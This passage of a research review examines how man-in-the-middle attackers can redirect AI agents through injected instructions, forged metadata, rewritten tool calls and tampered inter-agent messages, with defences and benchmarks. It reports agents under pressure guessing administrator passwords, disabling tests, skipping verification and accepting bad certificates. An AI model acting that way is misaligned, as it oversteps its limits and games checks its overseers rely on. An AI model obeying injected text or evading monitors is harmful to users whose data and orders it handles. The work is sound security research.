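Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They asked 44 professional developers to write a Java function that opens a TLS connection, half of them with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Two of the 22 developers without Copilot wrote code that accepted any certificate, as did one of the 22 with it. These numbers are too small to show whether Copilot made a difference. None of the 44 programs checked that the certificate matched the server's name. Java's basic TLS connections skip that check unless the programmer turns it on, so the developers had omitted a step rather than disabled one.

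The developers had no certificate error to get around, because the researchers had already added the server's certificate to each machine's trusted list. The study therefore measures how often insecure code appears when the secure default works. Both studies also used models that are now old. Sonar, the company behind the Java scans, has since tested newer models, but Sarkar's *New data on code quality* gives no separate figure for certificate checks.

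### Pressure to finish or imitation of common code

Agents might bypass a failed check because their training rewards finishing tasks, or because they are imitating the code and advice they learned from. Ignorance of the danger is a weaker explanation, because Codex identified the man in the middle before it went ahead. Kozak and colleagues also found that a general security reminder at the start of a task corrected about 65% of the insecure actions they retested.

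Engineers at AI companies have seen behaviour that fits the pressure explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "overeager" for an agent that understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped verification.

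Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested the effect of pressure more directly. They gave eight models software repairs that were possible in principle and then blocked them, for example by making the source files read-only. In the runs that needed outside help, the agents typically had enough evidence that they were stuck after seven or eight steps, but made about 39 more tool calls on average. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck.

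The researchers then gave agents a tool for handing a problem to a person, with instructions to use it when they couldn't fix the problem themselves. The share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents could already end a run by reporting that they couldn't verify their work, so the offer of help made a difference beyond being allowed to stop. This is good evidence that pressure to finish causes unsafe workarounds in general. However, none of the twelve kinds of obstacle was a failed certificate check, and the benefit varied widely between models.

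The evidence that agents imitate insecure code from their training data is weaker. Sabra and colleagues consider training data the most plausible source of the flaws they found, because different models produced similar ones, but they didn't test this. Mousavi and colleagues describe a developer who told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer accepted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use, and it restored the check when the developer asked for a review. No connection had failed, so Copilot wasn't working around an error. This is consistent with imitation, but it is only one exchange.

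Jha and colleagues found that each newer OpenAI model they tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, weakened transport security more often. Sarkar reports that over part of that period, the most serious vulnerabilities in OpenAI models' Java code fell from 53 per million lines with GPT-5.1 to 16 with GPT-5.2. If imitation of bad code were the whole explanation, the two measures would probably move together. But they cover different tasks and flaws, so this only slightly favours pressure as an explanation.

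When an agent turns off verification after an error, the timing doesn't show whether it was responding to pressure or imitating common code. People usually turn off verification after an error, so a model that imitates them will do the same. Both causes may also work together, with pressure making the agent look for a workaround and common code supplying one.

An experiment could test whether pressure or imitation is the main cause by presenting agents with a bad certificate and varying two things independently. Half the runs would give the agent an accepted way to hand the problem to a person. Half the runs in each group would use a familiar tool such as curl, and the rest a new tool that appears in no training data but whose manual explains how to turn off the certificate check. If pressure is the main cause, agents should bypass the check with both tools, but much less often when they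 can hand the problem over. If imitation is the main cause, they should bypass it mostly with the familiar tool, and being able to hand the problem over should make little difference. Runs with a valid certificate would show how often agents turn off the check for no reason.

The new tool's error message shouldn't mention the option, since an agent could then copy it. Distinguishing a 20% bypass rate from a 10% one would take about 200 runs in each condition, by the usual statistical standards. The same runs would also measure how often a given agent continues after a failed certificate check, a figure missing from the Codex tests.

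## How does text inserted into a response change what the agent is working towards?

Once a connection has lost its protection, an attacker can put any text into the responses that cross it. The effect on the agent depends on which part of the exchange the attacker changes.

Suppose a company asks its purchasing agent to compare three suppliers' prices for 500 pairs of safety gloves and draft an order to the cheapest, using only prices quoted by the suppliers themselves. The task takes nine steps. At step 1 the agent reads the company's purchasing notes, and at steps 2 and 3 it fetches price lists from suppliers A and B over HTTPS. The link to supplier C begins with "http", so at step 4 the agent fetches C's list over plain HTTP, and a man in the middle can change it.

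Before that response arrives, the context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the notes and two genuine price lists (£2.40 a pair from A, £2.25 from B). Afterwards, it also contains whatever the attacker sent in place of C's list. The table compares an unaltered run with two attacks that are assumed to work, each of which changes only the response at step 4.

| Step | Genuine response | Added instruction | False price |
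|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Result from C | £2.60 a pair | £2.60 a pair, and a notice that buyers must first submit their account records | £2.10 a pair |
| 5 | Works out totals: A £1,200, B £1,125, C £1,300 | Opens the company's account records | Works out totals: A £1,200, B £1,125, C £1,050 |
| 6 | Checks B's delivery time | Sends the records to the address in the notice | Checks C's delivery time |
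| 7 | Writes the comparison, with B first | Works out the totals and writes the comparison, with B first | Writes the comparison, with C first |
| 8 | Drafts an order to B | Drafts an order to B | Drafts an order to C |
| 9 | Reports to the user | Reports to the user | Reports to the user |

### Why a model can't reliably separate data from instructions

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness that databases once had. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and a badly written program passes them to the database as part of its own command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the input separate so that the database can't interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model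 only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that every token in the context passes through the same attention mechanism, whether it came from the user, a document or an attacker.

Developers mark each part of the context with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to give tool output less authority than the user's request. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models keep track of these labels. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages with different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. They then labelled an entire short conversation about gardening as the user's words. The probes still classified the passages in the style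 of the model's private reasoning as reasoning, with an average score of 85%, the same as under the correct labels.

Style also affected what the models did. Ye and colleagues attached forged reasoning to harmful requests, and the models often complied. When the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most. The harness in the supplier task labels C's price list as tool output, but the agent may still give a notice some of the user's authority if it sounds like the user.

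However, models don't follow every instruction they read. In another of these experiments, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. All but one of the models followed the command in at most 2% of runs. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. The newest model in these tests, GPT-5, is more than a year old, and later models may resist this trick. But training only makes a model less likely to follow text it should treat as data, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that the training didn't cover. David C therefore thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that outsiders can always trick into acting for them.

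### How text from step 4 reaches step 9

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, write the way an ordinary agent builds its context as

*c*ₖ = *c*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ *τ*ₖ,

where *c*ₖ is the context after step *k*, *τ*ₖ is the new turn (the model's reasoning, its action and the result) and ⊕ means that the harness appends it. The altered result from step 4 is therefore part of the input to each of the five decisions that remain.

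If the model had an independent 5% chance of following the inserted text at each later decision, the attacker would have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five decisions.

Inserted text is more likely to redirect an agent when it arrives early in a workflow. Wen and colleagues used AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. In four-round workflows, the instructions succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. Earlier text has more rounds in which it can affect the agent, but this repeated exposure can't explain the whole decline. A constant chance of success per round that produced 60.5% over three remaining rounds would produce about 46% over two and 27% over one. Early text may matter more because the model has not yet settled on a course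 of action. The tasks may also differ, since AgentDojo plants its text in fixed places, which agents reach sooner in some tasks than in others. *ToolHazard* (2026) varied the insertion point while keeping the type of attack the same, and earlier insertions still succeeded more often.

Deleting the altered page doesn't necessarily undo its effect. At step 5, the model uses the false price to calculate a total of £1,050 for supplier C, and that total enters the context as the model's own work. If the harness then trims the price list to save space, the total remains and C still ranks first.

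### Added instructions

An inserted instruction changes the agent's goal if the model follows it. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who add a task to the user's and those who replace the user's task. The notice on supplier C's page adds a task, so the agent sends the account records to a stranger and still delivers a correct comparison and a sensible order.

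The instruction can take several forms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, a test suite for agents that use MCP, include three that arrive in a tool's response:

- The text poses as the user and announces a more urgent task.
- A false error makes some further action a condition for getting the result.
- A notice redirects the agent to a replacement tool, which carries out the actual attack.

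In the tests, the attacker runs a malicious MCP server. A man in the middle could insert the same text into a legitimate server's reply if the connection were unprotected.

Agents need to change their plans when a step fails, and false errors exploit this. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies systems in which a coordinating agent chooses which agent acts next, partly from status reports and error messages. In the simplest example, the user asks to see a file whose contents imitate a permission error and claim that the file must be run before anyone can read it. The file-reading agent passes this on, and the coordinator tells a code-running agent to run the file. The attacker's request reaches the coordinator as a report from a trusted agent, and it can succeed even when the individual agents are good at resisting ordinary injected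 instructions.

Patlan and colleagues found that an inserted instruction works better if it seems to follow from the user's task. They added steps to the stored plan of Agent-E, a web-browsing agent whose planner compares each step with the user's request. Steps unrelated to the request usually failed. They had more success with a chain that started from a recipe search, found nearby restaurants serving the dish, looked up the user's address to find the closest, and sent that address to the attacker's site. Linking steps like this increased the success rate of attacks on private data by 17.7%. Requests for an opinion were also much easier to manipulate than factual ones, so an agent that has to find the "best" supplier may be more exposed than one that has to find the cheapest.

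These experiments gave the attacker direct access to the plan. An attacker on supplier C's connection can't reach the plan, but one between the agent and the model could edit it if the harness sends it with each request.

### Altered facts and parameters

The false price, like the invented headlines in ClawTrap's demonstration, leaves the agent's goal unchanged. It contains no instruction for the model to refuse, and the agent's arithmetic is right, but the order goes to the wrong supplier. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, describes an attacker who changes the bank account in a transfer, so that the agent carries out the sequence of actions the user wanted but sends the money to the attacker.

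Wen and colleagues call this data-flow manipulation. In control-flow manipulation, by contrast, injected text makes the agent use different tools or take a different path. This distinction doesn't quite match the one between actions and goals. The false price also changes the path, because the agent checks C's delivery time at step 6 instead of B's, so a different path doesn't by itself show that the goal has changed.

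### Forged metadata

Agents often use metadata, such as the sender of an email or the author of a comment, to decide which text to trust. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that forge this metadata. The paper writes a call to the model as LLM(*I*, (*D*_T, *D*_U)), where *I* is the instructions, *D*_T is trusted data such as the sender's address, and *D*_U is untrusted data such as the body of the email. In both ordinary instruction injection and agent data injection, the attacker's text is in *D*_U. The model responds as if that text were part of *I* in instruction injection, and part of *D*_T in agent data injection.

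The attacker studied by Choi and colleagues can write only in the untrusted fields. In one example, the attacker sends an email whose body contains the punctuation that normally separates fields, followed by what looks like a second email from somebody else. The mail software correctly treats this as one message body, but the model may interpret it as two emails. The punctuation doesn't have to be correct. When the researchers used dollar signs in place of quotation marks, the attack still worked on GPT-5.2 in 38.8% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the standard version.

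Researchers tested forged text on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first attack, the user asked for a software fix recommended by a project's maintainer, and the attacker posted a comment that contained a forged comment from the maintainer. All three agents could be led to run the attacker's command. In a second attack, text in a proposed code change imitated the record of a tool call that had already fetched harmless code. The model reviewed the harmless code in the fake record, and the agent merged the malicious code in the actual change.

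Choi and colleagues also measured success rates on six models, all released in 2025. Attacks using forged fields succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the data was in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% when it came from a web page. They then tested a GPT-5.2 agent on a modified version of AgentDojo. With no added defence, data injection succeeded in 49.1% of attempts and instruction injection in 0.2%. Across the defences they tried, data injection succeeded in up to 50.0% of attempts and instruction injection in 0.0% to 0.7%.

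The two figures come from different sets of attacks, 108 new data injections that Choi and colleagues wrote and 935 existing instruction injections. GPT-5.2 may have been trained on attacks similar in style to the existing ones. The results are good evidence that resistance to injected instructions doesn't extend to forged data, but they don't show that newly written instructions would fail as often as the old ones.

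A man in the middle can often forge metadata without making the model misread punctuation. Suppose supplier C's page also lists offers from independent resellers, which the user has ruled out. The attacker relabels one reseller's £2.00 offer as C's own. The model reads the page correctly, and at step 8 the agent drafts an order to the reseller. The published success rates don't measure this direct method, which may work more often. Some metadata never crosses the intercepted connection, such as the harness's record of the tools it has run. To forge that, the attacker would have to imitate it inside the page, as Choi and colleagues did.

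Choi and colleagues say that the agent still performs the user's task but uses the attacker's data. This is true of the reseller's offer, where only the action is wrong. The forged maintainer's comment, however, amounts to goal redirection because it leads the agent to run a command that serves only the attacker, even though the model is still trying to apply the fix.

### Tool calls rewritten after the model has produced them

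On supplier C's connection, the attacker can only supply material for the model to read. An attacker between the agent and the model can change the model's reply after the model has finished it. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the reply as *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the explanation a developer reads and *c* is the part that software executes. The attacker replaces *c* with *c*′, and the agent executes *c*′ as if the model had produced it. Training a model to resist injection doesn't prevent this. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that an agent behind an API router can't tell whether a reply is exactly what the provider sent.

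Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, describe increasingly subtle ways for a router to tamper with a model's reply. The router can replace the reply with a malicious tool call, or keep the genuine calls and add another. It can also rewrite the explanation to match the altered call. In the most elaborate attack, the router generates a new reply with the same model, blending the word probabilities from an ordinary prompt with those from a prompt that contains the attacker's call.

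Suppose all three price lists in the supplier task are genuine. At step 8 the model returns a tool call to save a draft order to supplier B, and the attacker changes it to a call that sends an order to a different company. This changes the action but not the model's goal, and nothing in the model's context was false when it made the decision.

At step 9, however, an ordinary harness sends the conversation back with the altered call recorded as the model's own. The model may notice the mismatch and tell the user, or it may continue as if it had made the altered call itself. An attacker who controls both directions can hide the mismatch by restoring the original call in the next request and changing its result to match. Luo and colleagues assume an attacker with this two-way access. In their multi-step version, the attacker divides a larger aim into stages, passes on any genuine reply that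 helps and alters the others. A series of rewritten calls can direct the whole workflow, rather than a single action, towards the attacker's goal without the model ever adopting that goal.

Both studies concern routers that users have authorised to decrypt their traffic, and both exclude network attackers. But a network attacker who gets past the certificate check, which the flaw in Coder's proxy allowed, can read and rewrite the same messages.

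### How this attacker differs from one who plants text on a page

Once inserted text is in the context, it affects the model in the same way whether an attacker posted it on supplier C's website or added it in transit. An attacker who posts text on the site, for example in a product review, can be anywhere in the world. A man in the middle doesn't need access to the site, but does need a position on the network path and a connection that the agent has failed to protect.

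Planted text usually has to work as first written. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a service provider puts text in its own record to steer an agent's recommendations. The provider doesn't see the user's later replies and can't rewrite the text to answer them, so any response to those replies has to come from the agent's own reasoning. A man-in-the-middle attacker can try different wording whenever the agent makes another unprotected request. For example, if the agent ignores the notice at step 4 but returns to C's site at step 6 for delivery terms, the attacker can insert a reworded notice.

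How well a man in the middle can adapt depends on which connection they intercept. An attacker on the connection to supplier C sees the agent's requests to C but not the prices from A and B, which arrived over HTTPS, so the false price of £2.10 would be a guess unless those prices were public. An attacker between the agent and the model could read the entire conversation, wait until both prices were known, and set C's price just below the lower one.

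A man in the middle can also alter one response to one agent and leave the website unchanged for everyone else. Text planted on the website itself can reach every agent that visits the page, but the site's owner and other visitors may see it too. A man in the middle can change any part of the page, including the supplier's price and bank details, which someone who can only post a review does not control.

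Research on planted text therefore covers only some of what a man in the middle can do. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which proposes a defence against indirect prompt injection, explicitly assumes that all retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering. Choi and colleagues likewise assume that the services supplying an agent's data report the sender and other metadata faithfully. This assumption fails if an attacker can alter the response on its way to the agent.

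## What have experiments with altered agent traffic found?

Two laboratory studies gave an attacker control of an agent's traffic and measured what the agents did next. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) altered messages between agents. Fu and colleagues tested their methods of tampering with a model's reply, described above, on four coding agents. Both teams let the attacker read the traffic from the start, so their results show what happens after an interception, not how easy it is to intercept the traffic.

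### Messages between agents

The Agent-in-the-Middle attack from He and colleagues targets a group of agents working together on a task. The attacker can read and change only the messages going to one of them. The attacker knows the task, but not how the agents connect to one another or which models they use, and can't tamper with the other agents, links or tools. A network attacker who has found one unprotected link would be in much the same position.

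The attacker uses a language model to write instructions for the victim. At exchange *t*, it produces

*I*ᵗ = *A*(*I*ᵗ⁻¹, *M*ᵗ, *G*),

where *A* is the attacker's model, *I*ᵗ⁻¹ is its previous instruction, *M*ᵗ is the set of intercepted messages and *G* is the attacker's goal. The model judges how well the previous instruction worked, then writes a new one that suits the victim's role. In He and colleagues' example, one agent correctly explains a biology question, and the attacker tells the next agent that the question is risky and that it shouldn't help. That agent replies to the others, so the attack spreads over links the attacker doesn't control.

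The experiments used AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for building systems of cooperating agents, and every model was GPT-4o. The agents answered biology and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and wrote programs for two sets of coding problems, HumanEval and MBPP. In some runs, the attacker tried to make the system refuse to help. In others, the attacker tried to shift each multiple-choice answer forward four letters, for example from A to E, or to add a function that scans file and folder names on the user's computer. The table gives the range of success rates across both frameworks.

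| Structure | Changed answer | Added function | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: three agents, each passing work to the next | 77.4–93.1% | 95.2–98.5% | 84.5–99.3% |
| Tree: two pairs of agents, each pair reporting to a parent | 40.7–52.3% | 90.4–94.7% | 69.5–93.7% |
| Complete: three agents that all talk to one another | 43.9–72.6% | 92.4–96.3% | 74.8–97.1% |
| Random: four agents whose links change with each task | 40.8–61.2% | 73.1–82.6% | 63.8–96.3% |

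The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in all 64 combinations of framework, structure, goal and question set, and more than 70% of the time in 50 of them.

The added function comes closest to goal redirection, because the system does both the user's task and something for the attacker. He and colleagues suggest that other agents accept the function because the program still does what the user asked. Changing an answer is more noticeable. It would also be easy to block in this experiment, because MMLU questions have only four options, so shifting the answer by four letters always gives an invalid one. The refusals matter least on a real network, where an attacker who controls a link can drop the messages instead.

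In follow-up tests, the attack's success rate sometimes fell below the 40% minimum. He et al. wrote the attacker's prompts at three levels of persuasiveness and used the strongest in the main experiment. With the weakest, the success rate for changing biology answers in AutoGen's complete structure fell from 43.9% to 13.6%. The victim's position had an even larger effect. In the same structure, intercepting messages to the third agent to speak, instead of the second, raised the rate to 95.3%, probably because later messages have more influence on the final decision.

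He and colleagues also attacked two systems that imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as architect and programmer. MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, added the attacker's function in 75.7% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, the rate was between 45.4% and 69.3% when the attacker intercepted messages to the chief technology officer or the programmer, but zero when the messages were to the chief executive or the chief product officer. ChatDev specifies the goal and expected output of each phase, and those two roles don't take part in the coding phase. A system that specifies exactly what each agent must produce may therefore be harder to attack than one that lets agents discuss the task freely.

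The evidence on model strength is less clear. He and colleagues report that replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o as the attacker's model raised the attack's success rate from 43.9% to 57.9% when the victims also ran GPT-4o. But their main results give 43.9% for what appears to be the same test with GPT-4o for both attacker and victims, so at least one figure may be mislabeled.

### A replication with newer models, and some defences

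In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on Gemma-4-31B, an open model that Google released in April 2026, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rebuilt the attack from its published description because the original code isn't public. Their attacker copied the format of each intercepted message and presented its own instructions as orders from the system's administrators.

The attack still worked, but its success rates varied differently across frameworks and structures. In AutoGen, Gemma added the malicious function to every program in every structure. In Camel, it did so in 16.4% to 59.1% of cases, compared with 73.1% to 98.5% in the original study by He and colleagues. That study found that chains were the easiest structure to attack. With Gemma, the chain was the most resistant structure in AutoGen on multiple-choice questions, with an attack success rate of 20.1%, but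 the least resistant in Camel, at 89.8%. The rate for Camel's tree fell to 1.4%.

The two teams used different models, questions and attack prompts, so it is unclear which caused the differences. Lun and colleagues treat their undefended success rates as only indicative. Still, the results suggest that designers can't make a system safe just by choosing how its agents connect. MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro remained highly vulnerable, with attack success rates of 90% on HumanEval and 100% on MBPP. Both models are well behind the strongest available in late 2026, whose resistance to this attack is unknown.

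Lun and colleagues' own defence sends each message over several routes, such as different gateways or regions. With *k* = 2*t* + 1 routes, *t* + 1 carry the message and a digest (a short fingerprint computed from the message), and the other *t* carry only the digest. The receiver accepts the message only if more than half of the *k* routes report the same digest. With five routes, the attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two, and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows from the majority rule.

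An attacker who compromises equipment shared by several routes controls all of those routes, so the largest group that shares equipment must contain fewer than *k*/2 routes. A user's Wi-Fi network normally carries every route. If that network is hostile and the agent uses plain HTTP or ignores bad certificates, the attacker can change all five copies. Working TLS would stop that attacker without any voting. Lun and colleagues designed the defence for gateways that users allow to decrypt their messages.

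A second model that judged each message reduced the attack's success to nearly zero in AutoGen and Camel, but in one set of tests it blocked 44.2% of harmless outputs. In MetaGPT, the judge helped only partly and increased token use 35-fold.

In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for a filter that needs less computation. They fed each message to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded its attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. Simple classifiers used those weights to flag six kinds of fault, including factual errors, faulty logic and irrelevance. The filter caught 79.5–87.1% of the attacker's messages and wrongly flagged 6.7–9.6% of messages in normal runs. The attack's success rate fell from 73.5–94.6% to 14.1–24.8%.

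A stricter rule removed any agent with more than 80% of its recent messages flagged, which cut the attack's success rate to 2.5% or less. However, a man in the middle could use this rule to get an honest, reliable agent expelled by altering its messages. The tests by He, Dai and colleagues also covered only attacks that make agents refuse to help. A message that adds one plausible function to a working program may be harder to spot.

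An attacker can also prepare for a defence. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied systems in which several agents answer the same subtask and a manager combines their answers. Their attacker controls some of the agents and refines false answers on a private copy of the system before sending them. This attack beat every earlier one they compared it with, and reached 100% success against some existing ways of combining answers. In the strongest version, the attacker also knows the honest agents' answers. Wang and colleagues think this would rarely be possible in practice, but say that an attacker who has compromised the agents' communication channels could know them.

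### Replies from a model to a coding agent

Fu and colleagues studied attacks from a router between a coding agent and its model. An earlier survey had found that some routers in use tampered with tool calls, but it didn't track what the agents did afterwards. To find out, the researchers built SIDEL, a test system that sends the agent's traffic through a router they control.

A model's reply, *r* = ⟨*r*_txt, *r*_act⟩, consists of an explanation, *r*_txt, and tool calls, *r*_act. The router receives *r* and delivers an altered reply containing a malicious call, *a*⁺. The table shows the four levels of tampering.

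| Level | Reply delivered to the agent | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | ⟨ε, *a*⁺⟩ | The malicious call replaces the whole reply, and the explanation is empty (ε) |
| L2 | ⟨*r*_txt, *r*_act ∥ *a*⁺⟩ | The genuine reply stays, with the malicious call added after the real ones |
| L3 | ⟨ψ(*r*_txt, φ(*r*_act)), φ(*r*_act)⟩ | φ inserts the malicious call, and ψ rewrites the explanation to match |
| L4 | A newly generated reply | The router blends the wording of a clean reply with that of a malicious one |

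For L4, the router runs the model on two prompts at once. One contains only the task and its history. The other also contains the genuine reply, the malicious call and an instruction to include it. At each step the router picks the next token from a mixture of the two sets of probabilities,

*p* = α*p*⁺ + (1 − α)*p*⁻,

where *p*⁺ comes from the prompt with the malicious call, *p*⁻ comes from the clean one, and α is 0.75. A token with a 90% chance under the malicious prompt and a 2% chance under the clean one gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 2%, or 68%. The result reads smoothly and contains no edited passage for a reviewer to find. The attacker needs access to the model's token probabilities, which is easiest with an open model that anyone can run.

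The researchers wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 each for running harmful code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software. Of these, 277 run a command, 74 create a file and 49 edit one. The agents worked on three real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software repair tasks. For each test, the researchers recorded a normal run, replayed the model's replies and altered one at a random turn. Trying every call on every task took 1,200 runs per configuration.

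Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any level, across 16 configurations and 19,200 runs. The agents ran in their most permissive modes, which let them act without asking the user.

More restrictive modes made no difference. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to only read files, but it relies on instructions to the model to enforce this. The malicious call arrives after the model has finished its reply, so those instructions can't stop it. Some other modes ask a model to review risky actions, but the request goes through the same router, which can also tamper with the reviewing model's answer. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so their results don't show how often a developer would have caught the attack.

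They also ran Claude Code with four different models behind it, using only L1, and again it blocked nothing. Task completion fell by only 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with models from the Kimi and Qwen families. A developer who checked only whether the agent had fixed the bug might well see nothing wrong.

In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. It read the relevant rule and its tests, as it should. At turn 4, the router inserted a command that downloaded a script with certificate checking turned off and then ran it. The command was executed without review, although it had nothing to do with the bug.

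The replay method limits what these runs can show about later turns. All the other replies came from the recording, so the model couldn't react when the strange command appeared in its history. A live model might have noticed the command and warned the user, but only after the agent had run it.

Against an unattended agent, the crudest tampering (L1) worked as well as the most elaborate (L4), so disguise helps the attacker only when something checks the reply. Runs were also slower at the subtler levels, with the average turn taking 15 to 19 seconds at L1 and 33 to 42 seconds at L4, depending on the agent.

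### Allow-lists and review by a second model

Fu and colleagues then added two kinds of check to Claude Code. An allow-list permitted a call only if every web domain and software package it named was approved. Alternatively, a second model reviewed each call using the task and the agent's recent actions as context. The table shows the share of malicious calls that each check blocked. The last column shows the share of all blocked calls that were harmless, across the four levels.

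| Check | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | Harmless share of blocked calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7–43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 14.9–20.4% |

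The allow-list missed most attacks because many of them, such as a bug written into a local file, don't involve an unfamiliar domain or package. Model reviewers did better in most cases, but at L2 to L4 even the best one let through nearly half the malicious calls. All four reviewers did worse at L2, where the malicious call came with a genuine reply, than at L1. Further changes, which rewrote the explanation or blended the wording, had a smaller and less consistent effect. They hurt the two DeepSeek reviewers slightly, made little difference to Qwen and if anything helped Kimi.

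The set-up caused part of the problem, because calls that edit a file never triggered a review. These made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so even a perfect reviewer could have blocked only about 88%.

The judge in Lun and colleagues' experiment was much more successful at stopping attacks, in AutoGen and Camel, than Fu and colleagues' reviewers were. Its task may have been easier, since it had to recognise one function or an impossible multiple-choice answer, whereas the reviewers faced 400 different calls in 34 categories.

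SIDEL altered only one reply per run, but a real attacker could try again. If a reviewer blocks 64.4% of malicious calls and each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts gets through about 73% of the time (1 − 0.644³). Repeated attempts would also give the user more warnings if the agent reports what it blocks.

Fu and colleagues connected the reviewers directly to the model providers, so the router couldn't change their verdicts. On a hostile Wi-Fi network, the connection to the reviewer would also pass through the attacker, so a separate reviewer helps only if the agent checks that connection's certificate.

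### Benchmarks for a hostile network

No published benchmark appears to test the whole attack, which would require placing an agent on a hostile network, letting it handle plain HTTP or a bad certificate, and recording whether its task changes. Nußer's tests came closest but covered only Codex. Three other projects test parts of the attack.

In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks on MCP, including a man-in-the-middle attack. They ran each attack 15 times on Claude Desktop with Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the coding tool Cursor. The man-in-the-middle attack succeeded every time on all three. The two protections they tried look for malicious content and didn't apply to this attack.

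The 100% figure sounds like proof that the agents obeyed the attacker, but it measures something narrower. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it breaks one of their rules for a secure MCP system. The rule for the connection is

Received(*m*) ⇒ Sent(*m*),

meaning that any message *m* that arrives must have come unchanged from an authenticated sender. An altered message breaks this rule on arrival, whatever the model does with it. Their separate test of indirect prompt injection, where the model does have to act on the text, succeeded in 33.3% of trials on Claude Desktop, 26.7% on Cursor and none on OpenAI's platform. Most of the failures were technical errors, not refusals, so these numbers aren't a good measure of resistance either.

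*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in testing TLS downgrades directly. In one scenario, agents acting as doctors discuss ten medical cases while the researchers try to force weaker encryption, present expired or self-signed certificates, use the wrong hostname and replay old messages. They compare A2A, ACP and two other agent protocols. The researchers check whether the connection resists these attempts, but they don't feed altered text to an agent when an attempt succeeds.

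For testing that later stage, Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) provide *IPI-proxy*, which sits between a browsing agent and the web and inserts hidden instructions into real pages as they arrive. Testers can choose from 820 instructions from six earlier benchmarks, three ways of hiding them, and six positions in the page. A separate server records any request the agent makes to the attacker's address. The tester configures the agent to use the proxy, so the tool doesn't measure whether the agent would have accepted the interception. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues report no success rates.

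A full test could combine these methods. It could give the agent a link to a page served over plain HTTP or with a bad certificate, and if the agent continues, use a proxy to alter the page and compare the agent's later actions with those in an unaltered run. This would distinguish agents that refuse the connection from those that accept it but ignore the inserted text.

### What carries over to a downgrade attack

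For a man in the middle to do harm, the attacker must gain control of the traffic, the agent must act on the altered text, and the action must affect the outcome. The overall chance is

P(control) × P(agent acts | control) × P(harm | agent acts).

He and colleagues and Fu and colleagues set the first term to 1 and mostly measured the second.

In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran 975 pairs of tasks, each with a malicious and a harmless version, in fields such as finance and healthcare. The attacker was a legitimate participant who sent misleading messages or made false claims about its abilities. The attack's immediate success rate was often 90% or higher, but the rate at which these successes led to real consequences ranged from 7.1% to 100%. For example, one agent might accept a false payment approval from the wrong service, but a later agent could check the evidence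 and put the payment on hold.

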